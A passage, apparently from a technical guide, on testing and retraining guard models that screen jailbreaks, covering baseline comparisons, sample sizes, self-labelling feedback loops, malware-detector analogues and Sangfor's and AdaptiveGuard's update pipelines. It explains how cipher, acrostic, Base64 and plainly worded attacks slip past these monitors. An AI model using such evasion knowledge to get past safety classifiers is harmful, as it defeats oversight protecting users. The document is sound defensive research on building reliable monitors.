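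Qwen's result is much better. Attack success fell from 15.4% to 7.3%, while benign refusals rose from 1.4% to 6.7%. If the added refusals had been random, attack success would have fallen only to about 14.6%. The comparison is rough because each attack has several turns, but attack success rates alone would not have shown this difference between the two models.

### Building a test that both constant verdicts fail

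A release test starts with an anchor set that contains both harmful and benign items. The developer should choose the harmful ones from the written policy, past incidents and the work of outside testers, not from the classifier's own flags. All items in the set must stay out of training, and the developer should set the threshold before seeing the results.

At least two people should label each item without seeing the classifier's verdict, because human labels are also uncertain. In the car advertisements, pairs of annotators made the same choice only 52.5% of the time. That task offered about 16 options per decision, so two reviewers of a safety verdict should agree more often, but they will still disagree on borderline messages. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate "disputed" label for such cases in a test of safety judges on Chinese questions and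 answers. Several models proposed the labels, and three experts then checked samples from different parts of the data without seeing those labels. This saves a lot of expert time, but most of the 37,660 labels come from models. A developer whose teacher was one of those models would need people to label the test items instead.

The developer should report every score alongside the scores of "always safe", "always harmful" and a classifier that flags the same share of items at random. These baselines are easy to calculate, but they change with the share of harmful items, so they need recalculating for each part of the test. In Yang and colleagues' data, between 0.93% and 3.35% of responses to plain questions were unsafe, depending on the model that answered, compared with 11.68% to 30.05% of responses to disguised questions. "Always safe" could therefore be up to 99% accurate on plain questions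 and up to 88% accurate on disguised ones.

**Slices.** A classifier can give the same verdict to every message within each slice of its traffic while its overall flag rate looks normal. Suppose 9,700 of 10,000 messages are in English and 300 in Spanish, with 70 harmful messages in English and 30 in Spanish. A classifier that flags every Spanish message and no English one has a flag rate of 3%, a true-positive rate of 30% and a false-positive rate of 2.7%. These overall rates look like those of a weak detector of harm, even though the verdicts depend only on language. The developer can find this problem by comparing the flag rate, true-positive rate and false-positive rate in every slice, such as each language, topic, message length and type of attack.

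Yang and colleagues showed that the type of attack matters by testing seven safety judges on responses to questions disguised in 21 ways. Two of the disguises were acrostics, which hide a message in, for example, the first character of each line. Both lowered the true-positive rate of all seven judges. Across all the disguises, no judge had both the highest true-positive rate and the lowest false-positive rate, so ranking the judges on either measure alone would have been misleading. The false-positive rates come from safe answers to risky questions, so a developer also needs to test on ordinary conversations to estimate how many false alarms users will see.

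Matched pairs, like the two front-door requests described earlier, also make good test items once a person has recorded which version is harmful. The classifier gets credit only if it flags the harmful version and passes the benign one. A classifier that always gives the same verdict scores zero. One that flags a random share f of messages gets a pair right with probability f(1 − f), which is at most 25%. One that flags every message containing the word "lock" also fails, because it gives both versions the same verdict.

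**Seeded positives.** The developer should also insert known harmful items into a copy of ordinary traffic and send everything through the complete system. This tests parts that a benchmark usually bypasses, such as the code that shortens long messages, applies the threshold and reads the verdict. Seeded positives would have immediately exposed Granite Guardian's ambiguous outputs in a system that treats unreadable verdicts as safe. A few known benign items similarly expose a system that blocks everything.

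### How many items the test needs

The number of labels needed depends on what the developer wants to learn. The table uses a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 2%, as in the starting model of the earlier example. The margins of error are for 95% confidence.

| Purpose | Items needed |
|---|---|
| Expose a total collapse to "safe" | 5 known harmful |
| Expose a total collapse to "harmful" | 5 known benign |
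| Estimate the true-positive rate to within 10 points | 62 known harmful |
| Estimate the true-positive rate to within 5 points | 246 known harmful |
| Estimate the false-positive rate to within 1 point | 753 known benign |
| Have a 95% chance of meeting a harmful item among the "safe" verdicts of a collapsed model, at a 1% base rate | 299 random "safe" verdicts |
| The same, at a 0.1% base rate | 2,995 random "safe" verdicts |

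Five harmful items are enough to detect a total collapse because a working model would almost never miss all of them. A model with a true-positive rate of 80% has about a 1 in 3,000 chance (0.2⁵) of doing so. Passing this test is much weaker evidence than failing it, because the partly collapsed model from the first section, which catches only 30% of harmful conversations, would still flag at least one of the five 83% of the time.

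The sample sizes come from the formula n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m², where p is the expected rate and m is the margin. With p = 0.8 and m = 0.1, n is 61.5, which rounds up to 62. The partly collapsed model would flag about 19 of those 62 items and the starting model about 50, so the test separates them easily. But a test with 62 items would miss a fall from 80% to 70% about half the time.

The formula assumes the items are independent, but 62 versions of one jailbreak template are closer to a single item. In Piet and colleagues' data, thousands of attacks came from only a few templates. The developer should therefore spread the items over many kinds of harm. If 62 items per slice is too many, five per slice will still reveal any slice where the classifier has stopped flagging altogether.

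Known items only test for kinds of harm that somebody thought to include. To find other kinds, reviewers have to read a random sample of the conversations that the classifier called safe. If the classifier calls everything safe, the share of harmful conversations among its "safe" verdicts equals the base rate b, and the chance that a sample of n conversations includes at least one harmful one is 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ. This chance reaches 95% at 299 conversations when b is 1% and at 2,995 when b is 0.1%.

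An audit of this kind is a poor way to detect a total collapse. The starting model in the example also left 20 harmful conversations among its 9,722 "safe" verdicts. A sample of 299 would contain at least one of them about 46% of the time, so finding one doesn't show that the model has collapsed. Finding none isn't conclusive either, unless the developer knows the base rate. If the base rate is 0.1%, a completely collapsed model has a 74% chance of passing an audit of 299 items. Testing the model on five seeded positives detects a total collapse with far less effort, but the audit is still worth doing because it can turn up unfamiliar harm.

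Reviewers' mistakes also matter more when harm is rare. If reviewers wrongly label 1% of benign conversations harmful, a sample of 299 will produce about three mistaken harmful labels, as many as the truly harmful conversations expected from a collapsed model when 1% of conversations are harmful. A second reviewer should therefore check every conversation the first labels harmful, which adds only a handful of reviews.

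## Updating a deployed detector from its own traffic

A detector that passes its release tests will still need updating, because attackers change their methods. The traffic it screens can supply new training data, but an operator who can't review all of it will be tempted to review only what the detector flagged. If they do, the harmful traffic it missed never gets corrected labels.

### What reviewers never see

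Suppose the 100 harmful conversations in the earlier example include 80 in plain words and 20 in a cipher. In the first week, the detector flags 78 of the plain ones, 2 of the ciphered ones and 198 benign conversations. Reviewers label all 278 flagged conversations correctly, and the other 9,722 enter the training data as "safe". Since 18 of the 20 ciphered conversations are now labeled "safe", the retrained detector learns to pass all ciphered conversations. The reviewers' corrections also cut its false alarms to 50. By the second week, attackers have noticed that the cipher works and use it in 60 of their 100 conversations.

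| | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flags that reviewers confirm as harmful | 80 | 39 |
| False alarms | 198 | 50 |
| Precision | 29% | 44% |
| Harmful conversations missed | 20 | 61 |
| True-positive rate | 80% | 39% |
| Ciphered requests in the training data, "harmful" / "safe" | 2 / 18 | 2 / 78 |

The number of attacks hasn't changed, and the next round of training will contain 78 wrong labels for ciphered requests instead of 18. The operator can't see this because they can fill in only the first three rows, which suggest an improvement. The detector raises fewer false alarms, more of its flags are correct, and attacks appear to have halved.

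Leaving unflagged conversations out of the training data would avoid the wrong labels, but the detector would then have only two examples of the cipher and no benign examples except its own false alarms. To find the misses, reviewers need a random sample of unflagged conversations, as in a release test. The operator can also use this sample to estimate how much harm is getting through.

A second detector that works differently can find more misses than random sampling, though the misses it finds will be a somewhat biased sample. Piet and colleagues built one to accompany their self-trained jailbreak detector. It starts from conversations in which a separate moderation tool flagged the language model's answer as harmful. It removes the harmful request from the prompt, inserts ten other harmful requests in turn, and counts how many kinds of harm the model then produces. If there are five or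 more, it classifies the prompt as a general-purpose jailbreak. They decided against using their own detector for the initial filter, because the system would then never examine the attacks that detector missed.

This monitor caught 51% of one kind of automated attack and 79% of another, counting only prompts that had produced harmful answers. The self-trained detector had caught at most 14% of either kind. The monitor's false-positive rate was about 1%, which would mean about 99 false alarms among the 9,900 benign conversations in the example. Piet and colleagues therefore suggest using it to show analysts possible new threats, and doubt that it suits automatic retraining.

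### Malware detectors that label their own updates

Malware researchers have more experience with this problem than guard-model developers. A malware detector gets worse as new malicious programs appear, and reliable labels for these programs arrive late because they require expert analysis or test runs in an isolated environment. Several groups have therefore tried updating detectors with the detectors' own labels. Most of the classifiers below use features of a program's code, so their results are only suggestive for guard models.

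DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector, used five linear models that voted on each new app. According to *MORPH* (Alam, Fieblinger and colleagues, 2024), when one model disagreed with the weighted vote, the system treated that model as out of date and retrained it to match the vote. No one labelled any apps after the initial training.

Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues (2021) re-examined DroidEvolver in *Investigating labelless drift adaptation for malware detection*. The original tests had used an unrealistic ratio of benign apps to malware, among other biases. According to Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025), in *ADAPT*, DroidEvolver performed much worse once Kan and colleagues corrected these biases, with a sudden, severe drop. Kan and colleagues called the cause self-poisoning, in which wrong labels made the models worse and the worse models produced more wrong labels. Their improved version,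 DroidEvolver++, delayed the decline but still deteriorated quickly when it relied only on its own labels.

A vote among five models doesn't prevent this, because the update makes the dissenting model agree with the others. If four models miss a new kind of malware and one catches it, DroidEvolver trains the one that caught it to label it benign.

**MORPH.** Malware changes more than benign software does, so an ageing detector mostly errs by calling new attacks safe, as in the cipher example. Alam, Fieblinger and colleagues designed MORPH, a neural network with monthly updates, around this asymmetry. It selects new malware labels at random from all those with a confidence of at least 60%, so that unfamiliar malware has a chance of being included. It then selects an equal number of the most confident benign labels. Every training batch is half original human labels and half new pseudo-labels.

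Tests of MORPH used Android apps from 2019 to 2021 and Windows programs from 2017 and 2018. Compared with the same network without updates, MORPH raised the average F1 by 4.07% on the Android apps and 0.83% on the Windows programs. False negatives fell by 14.78% and 5.74%, respectively. But the Android results still showed slight self-poisoning towards the end.

On the Android apps, MORPH's average F1 was 53.8%, against 23.3% for DroidEvolver++. Self-poisoning explains little of this gap, because DroidEvolver++ lost only 2.65% of F1 by updating itself. Most of the gap must come from its linear models, which did badly on the newer apps even without updates.

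Alam and colleagues explain that MORPH's rule also depends on false alarms being rare. If nearly everything the detector flags as malware is malware, even its low-confidence detections are useful for training. In the running example, 71% of the guard model's flags are wrong, so using the same rule could turn many of those false alarms into training labels.

The most useful result for an operator with a small review budget is that MORPH's self-labelled updates halved the annotation work. Human annotation of the 100 least certain apps every other month, with MORPH's updates in the months between, worked about as well as human annotation every month. Alam and colleagues concede that full automation isn't always possible. If a new malware family is so unfamiliar that the detector labels none of it correctly, it can't learn to recognise that family from its pseudo-labels.

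**ADAPT**, MORPH's successor, also keeps the original human labels, and it uses a separate confidence threshold for each class that adjusts as the data change. It trains on slightly altered copies of programs and uses mixup, which blends two programs and their labels into one training example. Mixup makes a classifier's confidence a better guide to whether it is right, which matters because ADAPT uses confidence to choose which of its own labels to keep. Alam and colleagues report that ADAPT beat competing semi-supervised methods on all five of their datasets, two of Android apps, two of Windows programs and one of PDF files. They also say that MORPH had high false-positive rates, plausibly because it learned from uncertain malware labels.

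Alam and colleagues expect self-training to work when the data change gradually. They illustrate this with two groups of points that slowly rotate around a centre. By the end, the original classifier mislabels most of the points. A classifier that retrains after each small turn stays accurate, because its current boundary still labels most points correctly each time. Piet and colleagues' results fit this expectation. Their weekly updates worked on jailbreaks that changed slowly, but their detector failed on attacks that looked nothing like the earlier ones.

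*LFreeDA* (Li and Bertino, 2025) uses one model to label programs and another to detect malware. The labelling model converts each Windows program into a small greyscale image and trains on old labelled programs and new unlabelled ones together. The method keeps a label only if the model's confidence is at least 95% and the program resembles the others with the same label. The detector then trains on graphs of how each program's instructions lead to one another instead of images.

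Li and Bertino tested this on malware collected between March and December 2024. In each month after the first, between 27% and 50% of the malware families hadn't appeared the month before. On average, filtering raised the share of correct pseudo-labels from 79.8% to 88.2% and kept 61% of the programs. At those rates, 1,000 new programs would have 202 wrong labels before filtering and 72 after, and the filter would discard about two correct labels for every wrong one. The updated detector was up to 12.6% more accurate than one without updates, and at most 4% less accurate than one trained on correct labels.

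Every monthly update starts from the same labelled programs from March to May and adds pseudo-labels only for the latest month. This is probably the most important safeguard, though the paper gives it little attention. It keeps October's mistakes out of November's training data, so errors can't accumulate as they did in DroidEvolver. But the labelled data grow older every month, and the test ended after five updates, so it can't show how long this works.

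LFreeDA also works best with at least 244 new examples of each class. If 1% of conversations are harmful, a guard model would need to screen about 24,400 to encounter 244 harmful ones, and far more to get 244 of one particular kind.

### Sangfor's guard: model-chosen examples, outside labels

At Sangfor Technologies, a security company in Shenzhen, the deployed guard model influences what its successor trains on but doesn't write the labels. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* describes six rounds of updates to this 1.7-billion-parameter model between April and June 2026. Two of the paper's eight authors work for Sangfor, and a third did the work during an internship there, so the paper is largely the vendor's account of its own product.

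Each round begins when Sangfor's security team confirms a new threat. The team learns of new jailbreak techniques from clients, its own attack exercises, research papers and online forums. It learns of new categories of harm mostly from clients, such as a bank that noticed requests for gambling advice getting through. The system also searches the traffic for unfamiliar content by measuring how far each conversation is from its ten nearest neighbours in the training data. It groups the most distant conversations and passes any group of at least 30 to the team. None of these routes depends on the guard having flagged the conversation, so they avoid the selection problem in the cipher example. They can still miss harm that resembles the training data if no client reports it.

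The team supplies a description of the threat and at least 30 examples. Other language models then write about 4,000 new examples, half harmful and half benign, and a separate check compares each label with the team's description. Each threat takes about two hours of human work. One reason the paper gives for keeping human confirmation is that people outside the company can influence any loop that learns from traffic they supply.

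Before its first update, the deployed guard made opposite mistakes on different threats. The table shows its results on gambling advice and on role-play, in which the user tells the model to play a character. The last column is calculated from the published size of each test set.

| Threat | Harmful items flagged | Benign items flagged | F1 | F1 of "always harmful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | 42.58% | 17.79% | 52.4% | 64.2% |
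| Role-play | 97.38% | 66.87% | 84.1% | 79.7% |

The role-play test set contains 1,260 harmful items and 643 benign ones, so 66.2% of it is harmful. Flagging everything would produce 1,260 correct flags, 643 false alarms and no misses, for an F1 of 2 × 1,260 / (2 × 1,260 + 643), or 79.7%. The deployed model's F1 was 84.1%, only 4.4 points higher, and it flagged two-thirds of the benign items. On the gambling test set, it scored 11.8 points lower than flagging everything would. Both test sets concentrate on cases the guard found difficult, so these aren't its error rates on ordinary traffic.

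If Sangfor had used the guard's own verdicts as labels, the next version would have learned to label most gambling advice safe and most role-play harmful. A single average over the two threats could have hidden both errors.

**Choosing examples by difficulty.** Sangfor instead uses the guard's mistakes to choose training examples. The guard judges each new example eight times, and an example counts as hard if any verdict is wrong or the guard's average confidence is 80% or less. The training set includes every hard example, plus some easy ones to preserve what the guard already does well. It has half as many easy examples as hard ones for the label the guard handles better, and a quarter as many for the other label.

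The paper compares this mix with three alternatives. The benign shares in the table are calculated from the reported totals.

| Training examples | Gambling: number | Gambling: F1 | Role-play: number | Role-play: benign share | Role-play: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4,000 | 97.32% | 4,000 | about 50% | 98.46% |
| Hard only | 2,080 | 90.06% | 1,674 | 66% | 89.37% |
| Hard, plus more easy ones of the badly handled label | 2,980 | 94.00% | 2,368 | 70% | 97.26% |
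| Hard, plus more easy ones of the well-handled label | 2,740 | 98.61% | 2,235 | 62% | 98.44% |

On role-play, the guard's mistakes were mostly false alarms, so the hard examples were mostly benign. A model trained only on those examples might overcorrect and start missing attacks, and its true-positive rate did fall to 89.37%. The extra easy examples reduce this imbalance but don't remove it.

The table's F1 score for role-play with hard examples only is probably a mistake. It is identical to the true-positive rate, but recalculating it from the reported rates and the size of the test set gives 93.6%. Leaving out the easy examples would then lower F1 by about 5 points, not the reported 9. The other F1 scores in the comparison agree with the published rates.

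Sangfor's mix performs about as well as the full set with 31% to 44% fewer examples, so its main benefit is that training takes less compute. The evidence that the direction of the imbalance matters is clearer for gambling, where reversing the proportions raised false alarms from 6 to 32 out of 399 benign items. On role-play, the reversal lowered F1 by only 1.2 points. The comparison also supports a more general warning that training only on a detector's corrected mistakes can make it worse at what it previously did well.

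In each round, Sangfor trains a new guard from the original base model on the selected examples from all rounds so far. If a round goes badly, it can discard the result without carrying damaged weights into the next version. After six rounds, the guard scored above 96% on all six new threats, and its scores on general safety benchmarks changed little or improved. On the first of those threats, harmful requests in classical Chinese, it scored 96.24%, down from 96.65% right after the update for that threat.

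The paper reports that an update took 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the earlier manual process. The system handled 14 of 15 new threats in two months. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language with little training data, which then went to the security team. These results suggest that frequent updates needn't cause collapse when labels come from outside the guard. They don't include a false-positive rate on ordinary live traffic, which an operator would need before copying the system.

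### What an F1 release rule lets through

Sangfor's system uses F1 to decide whether to release a new version. If the version scores below 90% on the new threat, the system generates new training data. If it scores at least 95% and has lost no more than 5 points on any earlier threat, the system releases it. Otherwise, the system runs a round of reinforcement learning that penalises missed harm more than false alarms. After two failures, a person takes over.

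This rule would have rejected "always harmful" on both test sets in the table. But it would accept a guard that flagged all 1,260 harmful role-play items and 132 of the 643 benign ones, because its F1 would be 95.02%. That guard would block about one in five benign role-play requests like those in the test set. On a test set that was more than about 90.5% harmful, even "always harmful" would have an F1 above 95%. Separate limits on the true-positive and false-positive rates would prevent both problems.

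Another weakness of the 5-point allowance is that it limits only the drop from one version to the next. A guard could lose 4 points on the same old threat in each of five rounds, 20 points in all, and pass every time. Sangfor's scores show no such decline.

### An update trigger that stayed silent

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, let the detector itself decide when to learn. AdaptiveGuard is a small classifier built on GPT-2, and it updates only when a prompt looks unlike its training data. To measure this, it takes the prompt's internal representation f and calculates the distance to the average safe and the average unsafe representation:

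d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)).

Here μ is the class average, and Σ describes how the features usually vary together, so an unusual combination of features counts as further away. The system starts an update only when the smaller of the two distances exceeds that of 99% of the training prompts.

This worked well on the ten kinds of jailbreak that Yang, Fu and colleagues tested, including prompts encoded in Base64 or written in Zulu. The trigger flagged 95.5% of the jailbreak prompts as unusual, and the detector typically reached its best performance on a new attack after two updates, each using one prompt.

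*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* tested AdaptiveGuard on Sangfor's six threats, and on two of them its update trigger never fired. One was misinformation about which country a territory belongs to, such as a question about whether hot pot restaurants in Chongqing have switched to Korean chilli paste, given that the city belongs to South Korea. The other was dangerous safety advice, such as switching on an extractor fan during a gas leak. The wording of these messages is ordinary, and only their content is harmful. Without updates, AdaptiveGuard's F1 was 18.80% on the territorial claims and 70.05% on the dangerous advice. Labelling every message harmful would have scored 82.1% on the dangerous advice.

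The comparison comes from a competitor, but the explanation follows from the design. The trigger measures distance in the detector's own representation, and a detector that has never learned to recognise a kind of harm may represent it much like harmless text. The harms it detects worst can then be the least likely to start an update. When no updates occur, an operator can't tell whether nothing has changed or the trigger has failed.

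The opposite error is also possible. The reported precision and recall imply that the trigger also fired on about 33 of 954 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%. In the running example, it would fire on about 340 benign conversations and 96 harmful ones. The experiment used only unsafe prompts for updates, but if an operator automatically labelled every prompt that set off the trigger "unsafe", more than three-quarters of the new labels would be wrong, and the detector would drift towards flagging everything unfamiliar.

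The published tests could miss that drift. After each update, Yang and colleagues tested the detector on new attacks, all of them unsafe, and on 954 ordinary prompts, of which 640 were unsafe. A version that updated all the network's weights caught 100% of the attacks and had an F1 of 80.0% on the ordinary prompts. If "unsafe" is the positive class, a detector that always answered "unsafe" would score 100% and 80.3%. A false-positive rate would have shown whether this version had collapsed, which these scores alone don't prove. The recommended version, which changes only small added matrices, scored 85.2% on the ordinary prompts, better than a constant verdict would. But it might still have learned to flag everything in Base64, and only a test on harmless Base64 messages would show that.

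### When to halt an update and how to undo one

Before seeing an update's results, an operator should write the rules for stopping it. The operator should also keep the current version running until the new one has passed. The rules below follow from the failures described above, but no study has tested them as a set.

- **Halt if either error rate crosses its limit.** The operator sets a minimum true-positive rate and a maximum false-positive rate for each kind of harm and each language, and tests them on an anchor set at the threshold planned for release. A good F1 or a good average doesn't excuse a failure in one group.
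- **Compare the new version with the best earlier one.** This catches a slow decline that looks acceptable from one version to the next. The anchor set needs new items for each new threat, but the old ones should stay in it.
- **Review the verdicts that changed.** Both versions should judge the same traffic, and reviewers should read a sample of the conversations on which they disagree. On the anchor set, suppose the new version misses eight harmful items that the old one caught, and catches one that the old one missed. If the two were equally good, a split at least this unfavourable to the new version would happen only about 2% of the time.
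- **Stop retraining if the flag rate moves without an explanation.** In the cipher example, it fell from 2.78% to 0.89% in a week. The number of attacks might have fallen, but the detector might also have stopped seeing them. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged conversations can distinguish the two, and until then none of that week's verdicts should become training labels.
- **Don't treat silence as a pass.** If an update trigger hasn't fired for a while, the operator can insert a few known examples of recent threats, including some in ordinary wording, to check whether it still works. If too few items have outside labels to test a new version, the old one should stay in place.

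These checks have to continue even after a series of successful updates. In Han and colleagues' image experiments, accuracy collapsed only after a long run of gains, and MORPH's self-poisoning appeared only in the later months.

To undo a bad update, the operator needs to restore the old weights with the threshold set for that version, so the two should be stored together. The operator also needs to remove the bad version's labels from the training set. Otherwise, the next update will learn the same mistakes again, even if it starts from the base model. Every label therefore needs a record of who or what wrote it, which version of the detector was involved, and when. The operator can then find and remove all the labels that the bad version wrote, along with any from later versions that were trained on them.

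The restored detector should then rescreen the conversations that the bad version passed, since some may be harmful. It will still be weak against the threat that prompted the update. Until a better version is ready, the operator can have human reviewers check conversations that resemble that threat, and can add the reviewers' labels to the next training set.
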